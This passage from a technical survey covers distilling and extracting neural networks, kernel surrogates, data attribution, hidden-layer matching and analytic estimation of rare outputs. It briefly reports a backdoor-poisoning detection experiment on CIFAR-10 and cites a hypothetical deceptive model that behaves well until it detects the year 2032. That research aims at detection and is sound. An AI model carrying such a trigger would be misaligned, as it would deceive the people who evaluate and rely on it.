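For a network with h hidden neurons, the algorithm uses O(h log(h/δ)) queries to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a network with identical outputs. Each query returns both the output and the input gradient. The bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs, d. The theorem assumes that no neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of the others. This stops jumps from cancelling out during the binary search, but it also means the network can't have more hidden neurons than inputs.

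The bound is independent of d because each gradient contains d numbers. Estimating a gradient from outputs takes d + 1 queries, and Milli and colleagues show that their method then takes O(dh log(h/δ)) queries in total. Input gradients therefore reduce the number of queries by a factor of about d, but reconstructing a network with one hidden layer is feasible without them. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) gives a method that works for any such network using only output queries.

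Milli and colleagues left deeper networks as an open question. In the working draft *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct them for an attacker who sees only the predicted label, but their implementation also reads gradients, hidden activations and some of the true weights. On small synthetic networks, the reconstructions agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of new inputs. On two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, agreement was only 56% and 58%.

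Labels constrain the weights even less than unrounded outputs do. Adding the same weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations to every class's score changes the output layer but leaves every label unchanged.

### Training a target model to match gradients

The algorithm above works only for one hidden layer, but a distiller can use input gradients with any architecture by adding them to the training objective. If f is the source model and g the target model, training minimises

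‖∇f(x) − ∇g(x)‖² + λ · (difference between the outputs)

where λ sets the relative importance of the outputs. Researchers often call this approach Sobolev training, after a family of mathematical measures that compare the derivatives of functions as well as their values.

Milli and colleagues tested gradient queries on image classifiers. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, reaching 95% accuracy took 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 output queries. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of network needed 100 gradient queries or 10,000 output queries. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, using gradients reduced the number of queries by only about a factor of 10. There was almost no reduction when a ResNet-18 had to copy a VGG11, so gradients may help less when the two architectures differ.

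These comparisons count a whole gradient as one query. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so estimating 10 gradients from outputs would take 7,850 queries. Only 1,000 ordinary queries gave the same accuracy, so an attacker without access to gradients would gain nothing by estimating them.

The result is different for an attacker who has no real images and must send random noise. With noise inputs, 10 gradient queries produced a model with 84% accuracy on MNIST, while 10,000 output queries produced one with 71%. This attacker might do better by using 7,850 output queries to estimate 10 gradients, if the estimates were accurate enough.

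### The weight gradient as a list of features

Let θ stand for all the weights and biases, and θ* for their values after training. For small changes to the weights, the output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ*) + ∇f(x; θ*) · (θ − θ*)

where ∇ now means the gradient with respect to the weights. The network behaves like a linear model whose features are the entries of the weight gradient. The similarity of two inputs in these features is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK:

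K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ*) · ∇f(x′; θ*)

The network f(x) = a · ReLU(x + c), with adjustable parameters a and c, illustrates what the kernel measures. After training, a = 2 and c = −1.

| Input x | Output | Gradient for a and c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 2 | 2 | (1, 2) |
| 3 | 4 | (2, 2) |

The kernel between two inputs measures how much training on one affects the output on the other. Between inputs 2 and 3, it is 1·2 + 2·2 = 6. Suppose a training step raises the output at x = 2 by adding 0.01 times its gradient to the parameters, giving a = 2.01 and c = −0.98. The output at x = 3 then rises from 4 to 4.0602, close to the kernel's estimate of a 0.01 · 6 = 0.06 increase. The output at x = 0 doesn't change, because the kernel between 0 and every other input is 0.

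The approximation fails when the weights move far enough to switch a neuron on or off. If c falls to −2.5, the linear formula predicts an output of −1 at x = 2, but the true output is 0.

Someone who can only query the network can't recover this kernel, because networks with identical outputs can have different kernels. The network a · ReLU(2x + c), with a = 1 and c = −2, gives the same output as the first network on every input. But its gradients at x = 2 and x = 3 are (2, 1) and (4, 1), so the kernel between them is 9 instead of 6. Estimating a weight gradient from outputs requires changing the weights, which someone who can only choose inputs can't do.

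If Boix-Adserà's tree method used the weight gradient as φ(x), it would still have the penultimate layer's activations, because these are the gradient's entries for the output weights. It would also have combinations that those activations lack. In the switch network, the gradient's entry for A's weight on x3 is 1 only when A is on and x3 is 1, which is the clause "x1 and x2 and x3". No linear probe on the activations of A and B could find this clause, because neither activation changes between (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

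The extra entries don't always help. If we take the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, every entry of the two-neuron network's weight gradient is 0 on both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The gradient therefore still can't represent the clause "x1", whose value differs between these inputs.

### Explaining predictions through training examples

A kernel can turn a network into a model that compares each new input with the training data. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, build such a "kernel surrogate". Its score for a class c is

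score(x) = b + W1·K(x, x1) + … + WN·K(x, xN)

where x1 to xN are the training examples, and the class has its own constant b and weights W1 to WN. Each term gives one training example's contribution to the prediction. Engel and colleagues add up the kernel over all the classes, then divide it by the lengths of the two gradients, so that an input's similarity to itself is always 1.

Engel and colleagues compared surrogates with networks in eight combinations of architecture and dataset, including BERT on a grammar task. Kendall's rank correlation between the two models' probabilities for the correct class ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. If there are no ties, the surrogate and the network put 85% to 94% of pairs of inputs in the same order. The surrogate was fitted to the training data instead of the network's outputs, so the agreement comes largely from the shared features.

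Kernels built from activations provide a useful comparison:

| Features in the kernel | Correlation, ResNet18 | Correlation, BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Weight gradient | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Activations from several layers | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Final hidden layer only | 0.63 | 0.52 |

For ResNet18, activations from several layers did almost as well as gradients. For BERT, gradients were clearly better, although the result for activations depends on which layers the researchers choose.

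Engel and colleagues also used the gradient kernel to trace some errors to their source. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed those images' labels, which taught a network to give the wrong label whenever the square appeared. They then flagged a test image if at least three of its five most similar training images, as measured by this kernel, had the square. This caught every altered test image with 99.99% precision. The final hidden layer's kernel had under 2% precision, but activations from several layers again did nearly as well as gradients.

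A kernel surrogate is seriously limited as a distillation because it needs a gradient from the source network for every new input, so it can't replace the network. It also stores a weight for every training example and class. It doesn't give a short explanation either. Engel and colleagues found that no small group of examples dominated any prediction they examined, and they warn that showing a user only the top few can be misleading.

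Kernel surrogates describe how a trained network's score breaks down, but someone debugging a dataset may instead want to know how the network would have changed without a certain example. Retraining gives the answer directly but is expensive. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, estimate it by treating the network as a linear classifier on its weight gradients. They multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it. If φ(z) is the shortened gradient for the prediction of interest and Φ is the matrix of those for all the training examples, the influence of example i is

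φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φi · (1 − pi)

Here p_i is the network's probability for the correct label of example i. Examples that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence therefore have little influence. The inverse matrix reduces the influence of directions that many examples share. TRAK averages its estimates over several networks trained on random parts of the data, then sets small scores to zero.

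To check TRAK's scores, Park and colleagues trained networks on 100 random halves of the training set and measured how well the scores predicted the ranking of the networks' outputs. On CIFAR-10 and a language task, TRAK matched a method that can require training tens of thousands of networks, and it ran 100 to 1,000 times faster.

Later work reuses parts of TRAK. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) applies its random projection to every method it compares on image generators. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) uses TRAK's estimator to study how data influence models of different sizes, and finds that the influence is consistent across sizes.

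Adding up separate influences can miss interactions, for example when two training tasks help only in combination. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) uses a nonlinear kernel to capture these interactions, and gradients to avoid repeated retraining. The correlation between its estimates and the results of leaving out one task at a time was 25% higher than for existing methods. On the language model Qwen3-8B, attribution accuracy improved by 18%. *Structured Kernel Surrogate Models for Multimodal Attribution* (2026) fits its kernel to test losses, which must be measured for each sampled selection of the data.

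### Finding features in the kernel

The NTK can also suggest which features a network has learned. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) computes the kernel for every pair of inputs in a dataset and takes the leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every input, so it is a candidate feature. Unlike a linear probe, this method doesn't require the researcher to name the feature in advance.

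Lin first tested the method on a small network that adds two numbers modulo 29. Researchers already knew that this network uses waves of different frequencies, so Lin could check the results against a known answer. The leading eigenvectors matched the waves for the first input number with a score of 27.54 out of 28, compared with 1.83 for random vectors. A later group of eigenvectors matched the waves for the sum with a score of 26.53.

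The first match was present before training, so it reflects the architecture and not something the network learned. The match with the sum rose during training, fastest around when the network began to get unseen additions right. In Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, the leading eigenvectors recovered grammatical features better than the same number of principal components of the activations.

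### A conjecture about which networks are hard to distil

If kernels describe how networks learn, they might help predict whether a target model can copy a source model. *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation* (Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues, 2023) compares the source model's outputs with the target model's NTK. A linearised model quickly learns patterns that match its kernel's leading eigenvectors, so outputs that fit those eigenvectors should be easier to copy.

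*On the Relationship Between Neural Tangent Kernel Frobenius Distance and Distillation* (2025) conjectures that, under NTK assumptions, the distance between two models' kernel matrices sets a lower bound on the difficulty of distilling one into the other. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the matrices' entries. The conjecture is unproven, and it can't hold for every pair of networks. The two versions of the two-parameter network have identical outputs, so a model that starts as one version needs no training examples to match the other. Yet their kernel matrices on the inputs 2 and 3 are about 10 apart. A precise version of the conjecture would need to exclude such cases.

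Because full kernels are expensive, the proposal uses centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a substitute. *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025) gives its formula:

CKA = tr(Kt Ks) / √(tr(Kt Kt) · tr(Ks Ks))

Kt and Ks contain the similarities between inputs in the source and target models, and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. Researchers usually compute these similarities from activations. A CKA of 1 means perfect alignment. Using CKA here also assumes that networks with similar activations learn in similar ways.

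### The cost of one entry per weight

The weight gradient has one entry for every weight, and a classifier has a separate gradient for each class. Lin calculates that storing the gradients of a language model with 100 million weights, for 1,000 inputs and 100 classes, would take 40,000 gigabytes. An iterative method can find the leading eigenvectors without storing all the gradients. In *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026) estimate that computing the neural tangent kernel of a ResNet50 on 1.3 million images would take at least 4.2 × 10^19 operations.

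Random projection reduces the cost by replacing each gradient with a shorter list of random combinations of its entries. This approximately preserves the products between gradients, which are all the kernel needs. Engel and colleagues shortened every gradient to 10,240 numbers:

| Network | Time, full kernel | Time, projected | Correlation, full | Correlation, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 389 hours | 1.12 hours | 0.78 | 0.74 |
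| BERT | 1,200 hours | 22 minutes | 0.81 | 0.80 |

They consider their implementation of the full kernel inefficient, so the real speed-up may be smaller. Projection also makes the features harder to interpret, because each number then mixes entries from the whole network and no longer corresponds to a single neuron or weight.

Mahowald and colleagues also replace the original dataset with a few synthetic inputs whose gradients cover nearly the same directions. This cuts the number of gradient calculations by a factor of 20 to 100. Combining it with projection and further gradient compression reduces time and storage by a factor of up to 100,000 on a mid-sized image task.

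None of these savings removes the error in the linear approximation. NTK theory is exact for infinitely wide networks, whose features stay fixed during training. Ordinary networks, including Lin's, change their features as they learn, so Lin presents the link between eigenvectors and features as an empirical conjecture. The correlations of 0.70 to 0.88 for kernel surrogates were also measured on particular networks and may not hold for others.

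## Does copying hidden layers produce a better small network?

A smaller network can learn from the source network's outputs alone, so distillation doesn't require access to the source's internals. But copying the source's hidden layers as well might make the smaller network more accurate or quicker to train.

### The two losses

The last step of a classifier or language model gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities:

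p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

The number τ is the temperature. If an image classifier gives "cat", "dog" and "car" the scores 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities at τ = 1 are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At τ = 2 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The higher temperature makes it easier for the target to learn that this image looks more like a dog than a car.

Ordinary distillation trains the target to match these probabilities, usually together with the correct answers:

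L_out = (1 − α) · L_data + α · τ² · KL(p_source ‖ p_target)

L_data is the usual loss on the correct answers, and α sets the balance between the two terms. KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p_i · log(p_i/q_i), which is 0 only if p and q are the same.

Romero and colleagues introduced hidden-layer matching in *FitNets* (2014), to help train target networks that were thinner and deeper than their source. They chose one hidden layer in each network and added a "regressor", a small learned function that converts the target's activations to the length of the source's. They first trained the target up to its chosen layer, then trained the whole network on outputs. Later methods usually use a learned matrix A as the regressor and train everything at once:

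L_total = L_out + λ · ‖A·h_target(x) − h_source(x)‖²

Here h is the vector of activations in the chosen layer, and λ is the weight of the new term. Sobolev training has the same form, with input gradients in place of activations.

### What controlled comparisons find

If matching hidden layers helps because the target learns how the source computes its answer step by step, it should matter which layers are matched. Yu, Wen and Mou (2025), in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, tested this by matching layers in nonsensical orders. Their source models had 12 layers and their targets had three (for translation, the encoder and decoder each had this many). The targets started with either random weights or weights copied from the source.

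| Layers matched | Inference, random start | Inference, copied start | Translation, random start | Translation, copied start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 77.4 | 8.02 | 22.36 |
| In order | 72.5 | 79.7 | 18.13 | 22.65 |
| In reverse | 69.3 | 79.2 | 17.15 | 21.57 |
| All to the middle layer | 74.0 | 79.4 | 17.16 | 21.89 |
| Random order | 71.2 | 79.3 | 16.70 | 22.04 |

The inference scores are percentage accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The translation scores measure how much the model's English-to-Romanian translations overlap with reference translations. Matching in reverse did nearly as well as matching in order, and both usually beat no matching. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because, seen from a layer of the target, the source's layers mostly lie in similar directions, so matching any of them pulls the target roughly the same way.

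The benefit was much smaller when the target started from copied weights, and in that case three of the four orders made translation slightly worse. On a data-to-text task, matching reduced the score of randomly initialised targets from 38.76 to about 33.

The choice of layer can matter in other settings. *Self-Regularized Flow Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by gradually transforming noise. Matching the target's layer 2 to the source's layer 10 gave the best results, and matching the target's layer 10 to the source's layer 2 gave the worst.

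*A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (Guigon, Dixon and Sander, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons. The source had 3.4 billion parameters, the targets had 123 million and 735 million, and training used up to 168 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Every method used the same amount of computation. Adding the hidden-layer loss to ordinary distillation made no consistent difference on the downstream tests. The two-phase method from *FitNets* slightly improved perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, but not the downstream scores. The study matched only the middle layer, so it did not test whether matching several layers would do better.

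By contrast, *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) reports gains of 2–3% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. Its targets consisted of layers copied from the source, Qwen3-8B, and had the same width, so they needed no learned map.

The learned map can itself be a weak point. In *CAFE* (2026), a study of speech recognition, the loss with a learned map soon stopped falling. A loss based on CKA, which compares the similarities between inputs instead of the activations themselves, kept falling, and each training step was about 2.8 times faster. In *KDFP* (2026), adding any one group of activations to an output loss through a random map gave the same accuracy, 0.4142. A learned map did better, but removing a group of activations changed accuracy only slightly.

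### The last hidden layer and a large vocabulary

The penultimate layer is a special case because only one linear step separates it from the outputs. If g is its vector of activations (after any final normalisation), the scores are

z = U·g + b

where U and b are fixed weights. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, U has 100,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Each output is a list of 100,000 scores, but the possible lists all lie in a flat space with at most 4,096 dimensions.

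A model with four tokens and a width of 2 shows why this is useful. Let g = (a, b′), and let U give the tokens the scores 0, a, b′ and a + b′. The product of the first and last tokens' probabilities always equals the product of the middle two. If the three most likely tokens have probabilities in the ratio 6 : 3 : 2, the remaining token has a relative weight of 3 · 2/6 = 1. The two most likely tokens wouldn't be enough, because their ratio gives only a or b′.

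The ratios between k probabilities give k − 1 equations for the entries of g. If g has 4,096 entries, it takes at least 4,097 probabilities to determine g, which then determines the other 95,903. Keeping only the top 100 probabilities gives 99 equations, which leave at least 3,997 dimensions of g undetermined.

Distillers often keep only the top k tokens, because storing 100,000 scores for every position takes too much space. They rescale the k retained probabilities to add up to 1, then train the target to match them. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows that this loss doesn't penalize errors in the total probability the target gives to the other tokens. In its example with 12 tokens, the top four should have a combined probability of 0.8. Lowering the target's scores for all four by ln 6 triples the probability of the rest from 0.2 to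 0.6, but the loss stays at 0 because the ratios among the four haven't changed.

A distiller with access to the weights can avoid this by storing g for each position and multiplying it by U during training to recover every score. At two bytes per number, g takes 8,192 bytes in the example, compared with 200,000 for the full list. Khanbayov and Kurban note that developers already use this method. They confirmed on seven source models that width + 1 tokens are enough to recover the full distribution. The published distillation methods they surveyed kept 14 to 500 times fewer tokens.

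They then distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into one with 1 billion parameters. Training on stored hidden states gave a perplexity of 11.656, almost the same as running the source model during training (11.653) and better than keeping only the top 256 tokens (12.150). Hidden states did better than the top 1,024 tokens for three of five pairs of models and worse for the other two, both Qwen3. Full outputs computed during training did worse by the same margin on those two pairs, so exact information about unlikely tokens doesn't always help.

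The difference was much larger when the target trained on text it had written itself. At positions where the source was uncertain, the average KL from the source was 4.03 with the top 100 tokens and 0.59 with all of them. At the other positions, it was 0.45 with the top 100 and 0.42 with all of them.

In this method, g is only a compact way of storing the outputs. The complete scores contain the same information, because U normally gives different scores to different values of g. Earlier layers can contain information that the scores lack.

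### Why raw activations are a doubtful target

Suppose a hidden layer has the activations (3, 1), and the next step multiplies them by the weights (2, 5), which gives 6 + 5 = 11. Rotating both vectors by a quarter turn changes the activations to (−1, 3) and the weights to (−5, 2), which gives 5 + 6 = 11 again. If the same rotation applies to every input, the two networks compute the same function. But a loss that directly compares their activations by squared distance would be 20 for this input.

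In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, Han (2026) randomly rotated the activations at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The average squared distance between the original and rotated activations was about 700,000 per input, even though suitable changes to the later weights would leave every output the same.

Not every layer allows arbitrary rotations. A ReLU neuron can't have a negative activation, so a ReLU layer generally allows only reordering and rescaling of its neurons. The vector that passes between layers in a transformer can be rotated more freely, but Han notes that normalisation steps can make the rotated network only approximately equivalent to the original. The objection also applies mainly to direct matching, because in the loss with a learned matrix A, A can compensate for a rotation of either network's activations.

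Han proposes matching only quantities that stay the same when all the activation vectors are rotated together. One is the table of dot products between the activation vectors for every pair of inputs, which depends only on the vectors' lengths and the angles between them. CKA, which is computed from this table, also stays the same when all the vectors are scaled by the same factor. Another option is to find the rotation that best aligns the two networks' activations before comparing them.

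Han's own experiments show that preserving these quantities isn't enough. Han damaged a language model and then trained it until its layers had a CKA of about 0.99 with the original. Its perplexity was still 100 to 10,000 times worse, and it almost never predicted the same next token as the original. Training on the original's outputs instead brought the perplexity to within about 1% of the original's, and the two models agreed on the next token 98% of the time. The earlier example shows how a model can have a high CKA but the wrong outputs. If the activations rotate to (−1, 3) but the weights stay at (2, 5), CKA is still 1, but the output is 13 instead of 11.

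Outputs also stay the same when a hidden layer is rotated and the later weights undo the rotation, which is why Han recommends matching outputs. *DistillLens* (2026) applies a similar idea to hidden layers by passing them through the output layer and comparing the resulting predictions. This improved on its output-only baseline for every pattern of layers it tried.

A hidden layer can also contain information that the target doesn't need. *Formalizing Limits of Knowledge Distillation Using Partial Information Decomposition* measures how much of a source's representation is relevant to a given task. It splits the information that two variables carry about a third into what they share, what each adds alone, and what only the combination reveals. If the source's layer stores two independent bits and the task depends only on the first, a target that stores the first bit has everything the task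 needs. Ordinary layer matching would still penalise it for leaving out the second bit, even though a small network has little capacity to spare.

### What happens to the source's mechanisms

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2026) compares GPT-2 small with DistilGPT2, a model distilled from it with ordinary output matching, to see which of a source's mechanisms survive distillation. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and DistilGPT2 has six layers and 82 million.

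The models had to continue a number sequence in short sentences, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." Haskins and Adams looked for the circuit each model used, meaning the attention heads and MLPs that matter for the task. They replaced each component's activations with averages from scrambled sequences and measured how much this reduced the gap between the model's scores for the correct number and the previous one.

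| Role of the attention head | Loss in GPT-2 small | Loss in DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated elements | 28% | No matching head |
| Detects numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moves numbers to the final position | 42% | 73% |
| Finds the next number | 35% | 78% |

DistilGPT2 kept three of the four roles but depended more heavily on each head. One of its MLPs also seemed to combine the work of two in GPT-2 small. The percentage drops exaggerate the difference between the models because DistilGPT2 started with a weaker preference for the correct number (3.75, compared with 6.12). Removing the head that moves numbers lowered this preference by about the same amount in both models (2.7 and 2.5). The comparison also can't separate the effects of distillation from those of size, because a six-layer model trained without distillation might depend on single heads just as much.

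Haskins and Adams also propose a score for how closely two models' components match in activations and importance. The score was 0.92 for GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2 on a task of identifying the indirect object of a sentence, which only GPT-2 small could do. A high score therefore doesn't show that the smaller model has inherited a working mechanism.

Circuit distillation tries to transfer a mechanism directly. Wadhwa and colleagues started from attention heads that earlier research had linked to a task. They disabled heads one at a time in both models and paired those whose removal led to similar performance. The training loss was then

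L = L_task + λ · Σ (1 − CKA of each pair)

The source was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the table gives the accuracy of a target with 3 billion. Training updated only the paired heads, which made up 11–15% of the target's attention heads. One task was to track which object was in which box, and the other was to infer what a character in a story believes.

| Training | Tracking objects | Inferring beliefs |
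|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Source's output probabilities | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Task loss and whole-layer CKA | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Task loss and CKA on paired heads | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Task loss and CKA on random pairs | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| CKA on paired heads only | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Source model | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The pairing matters, since random pairs left the target worse than before training. But the advantage over whole-layer matching is only two or three points. Using CKA alone had almost no effect, which fits Han's finding that similar activations don't restore a function by themselves.

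Wadhwa and colleagues also tested whether the mechanism had transferred to a 1-billion-parameter target. They ranked the target's heads by how much each affected the answer, then correlated this ranking with the ranking of the paired heads in the source. The correlation was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on the task loss alone and 0.55 after circuit distillation. This is good evidence that the paired heads took on more similar roles. But the method requires a known circuit and a target that can already do the task to some extent, so it can't replace general distillation.

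### Better networks or faster training?

Distillation might help mainly by making training easier. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation*, prove that it finds a good model faster than ordinary training for generalised linear models, which apply one fixed function to a weighted sum of the inputs. They also give conditions under which it speeds up a simple matrix approximation problem. In both their theory and their experiments on real datasets, distillation speeds up training but doesn't improve performance on new data.

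One possible reason is that labels are noisy. If the correct answer to an input is "yes" 70% of the time, it takes about 84 yes-or-no labels to estimate that probability with a standard error of five percentage points, whereas an accurate source gives it in a single output. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, an earlier theoretical paper by Phuong and Lampert, also found fast learning for linear classifiers. It attributed this to how well the data separate into classes, to gradient descent finding a favourable solution, and to expected error always falling with more training data.

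These theories cover outputs and very simple models, so they don't directly explain hidden-layer matching. But two results fit the same explanation. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, matching helped most when the target started from random weights and had the most to learn. Long training runs by Guigon and colleagues showed no consistent downstream gain. Circuit distillation is harder to explain this way, because faster training could explain its higher accuracy after a fixed amount of training, but less easily the change in what individual heads do.

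## Can the weights be analysed without running the network?

Most of the methods so far run the source network on many inputs, even when they also read its activations or gradients. An algorithm with all the weights could instead try to calculate the network's average behaviour from them. This would be useful for distillation because a target model's error is an average over inputs.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study a simple version of this task in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers, with n neurons in every layer. Its inputs are independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The goal is to estimate each output's average value.

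The usual approach is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the results. If an output has a variance of about 1, the average of N runs has a squared error of about 1/N. Reducing the squared error to ε² therefore takes about 1/ε² runs, or 10,000 runs for a typical error of 0.01. For a network of width n and fixed depth, each run takes on the order of n² operations, so the total is on the order of n²/ε².

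### Following the distribution through the layers

Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) use a method called cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all 0 for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal.

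The method keeps cumulants up to a chosen order K:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and the rest are 0.
2. At each weight matrix, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums. For example, the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means.
3. At each nonlinearity, estimate the cumulants of the activations from those of the weighted sums.
4. Continue to the output and return its mean.

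Step 2 adds no error of its own, but step 3 is usually an approximation. It writes the nonlinear function as a series of Hermite polynomials, which are suited to the normal distribution, and drops the later terms.

A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand:

z1 = 0.6·x1 + 0.8·x2

z2 = 0.8·x1 − 0.6·x2

output = ReLU(ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2))

Both z1 and z2 have mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The ReLU of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has mean 0.399σ and variance 0.341σ². The two hidden activations therefore each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, and these values are exact.

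The difference between the activations has mean 0 and variance 0.682, so its standard deviation is 0.826. If we treat this difference as normal, we get an average output of 0.399 · 0.826 = 0.329, but the true average is 0.282.

The estimate is too high because the difference isn't normally distributed. For a quarter of inputs, both neurons are off and the difference is exactly 0. Including the fourth cumulant reduces the estimate to 0.313. In a wide random network, the approximation is much better even without this correction, because each neuron adds up hundreds of activations, and such sums are close to normal by the central limit theorem.

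Covariances also matter in a larger network. When K is 2, the method estimates the covariance of two neurons' ReLU activations by multiplying the covariance of their weighted sums by each neuron's probability of being on. It calculates variances directly from the normal approximation instead. Unlike covariances between different neurons, variances don't shrink as the network gets wider, so errors in them would persist. When Wu and colleagues removed this separate calculation of variances and a related adjustment, a wider network no longer gave a smaller error.

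### How much computation does it save?

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a network of width n, cumulant propagation can reach a squared error of order ε² using on the order of n/ε² operations. Sampling takes n²/ε², so the reduction grows in proportion to the width. Part of this reduction comes from storing the cumulants compactly. A network of width 256 has about 17 million third-order cumulants per layer, but the method can store them in a factorised form that is about n times smaller.

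The theorem has several conditions:

- The weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with variance 2/n.
- The depth stays fixed as the width grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials, which excludes ReLU. Wu and colleagues expect the result to extend to other functions.
- The target for the squared error is at most of order 1/n², but no smaller than some fixed power of 1/n.

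The guarantee is also an average over random networks, so the estimate could be poor for a particular one.

The experiments used ReLU networks. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions needed roughly 10 to 100 times less computation than sampling for the same error, and over 100 times less in some cases. They beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With two hidden layers, the reduction in computation was about 1,000-fold, but with eight, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows with depth L as (L/n)^K, whereas the error from sampling doesn't grow with depth.

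These figures are counts of arithmetic operations. When measured in running time, the method still beat sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but it generally performed worse relative to sampling than the operation counts suggest. Wu and colleagues attribute this largely to inefficient code.

### Estimating rare outputs

Sampling is particularly bad at estimating the probability of a rare output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, calls this task low-probability estimation. If an event is much rarer than one in N, a sample of N runs will almost always miss it, whether its probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

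To test cumulant propagation on this task, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues replaced the network's last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 when the weighted sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the sum exceeds 3. Cumulant propagation used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network.

If an event has a probability of one in 569,500, a sample of 5,695 runs would miss it about 99 times out of 100 and give an estimate of 0. Otherwise, the estimate would be at least 100 times too high. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% at this probability. It beat every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695. For rarer events, no method did much better than guessing 0.

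One alternative estimated the mean and variance of the last weighted sum from samples, then assumed the sum was normally distributed. It did worse because the third cumulant, which is zero for a normal distribution, strongly affects how often the sum exceeds a threshold far from its mean.

ARC wants these estimates for safety. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure might be too rare to appear in tests but become common when the inputs change.

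Plain sampling is a weak baseline for rare events, because other algorithms that run the network can also do better. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into a sequence of less rare ones and multiplies their conditional probabilities. For instance, an event with a probability of 10^−9 could be the last of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of happening given the stage before.

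### Distillation without any inputs

The estimates are differentiable, so gradient descent can use them to train a network. One application, which Wu and colleagues call "mechanistic distillation", trains a target network to reduce an analytic estimate of its distance from the source network, without running either network on any input.

In their experiment, the source was a random network with four hidden layers of width 16. The target had four hidden layers of width 8. Both had 16 inputs and 16 outputs. For each pair of outputs A and B, the loss was the average squared difference:

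E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

If both outputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, their expected squared difference is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2. To estimate the covariance, Wu and colleagues treated the source and target as two halves of one larger network that receives the same input twice, then propagated means and covariances through it.

For comparison, they trained another target by ordinary distillation on 36 random inputs per step, which took about as much computation as the analytic estimate. Both targets trained for 256 steps. Mechanistic distillation worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary distillation.

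Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, their method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the target stops being random as it trains. Second, sampling errors vary from step to step and partly cancel, while the analytic estimate has a consistent bias that can build up.

The method also needs a mathematical description of the input distribution, which a PAC-distillation algorithm doesn't receive. Wu and colleagues list handling distributions known only through samples as an open problem.

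### Could analysis always match sampling?

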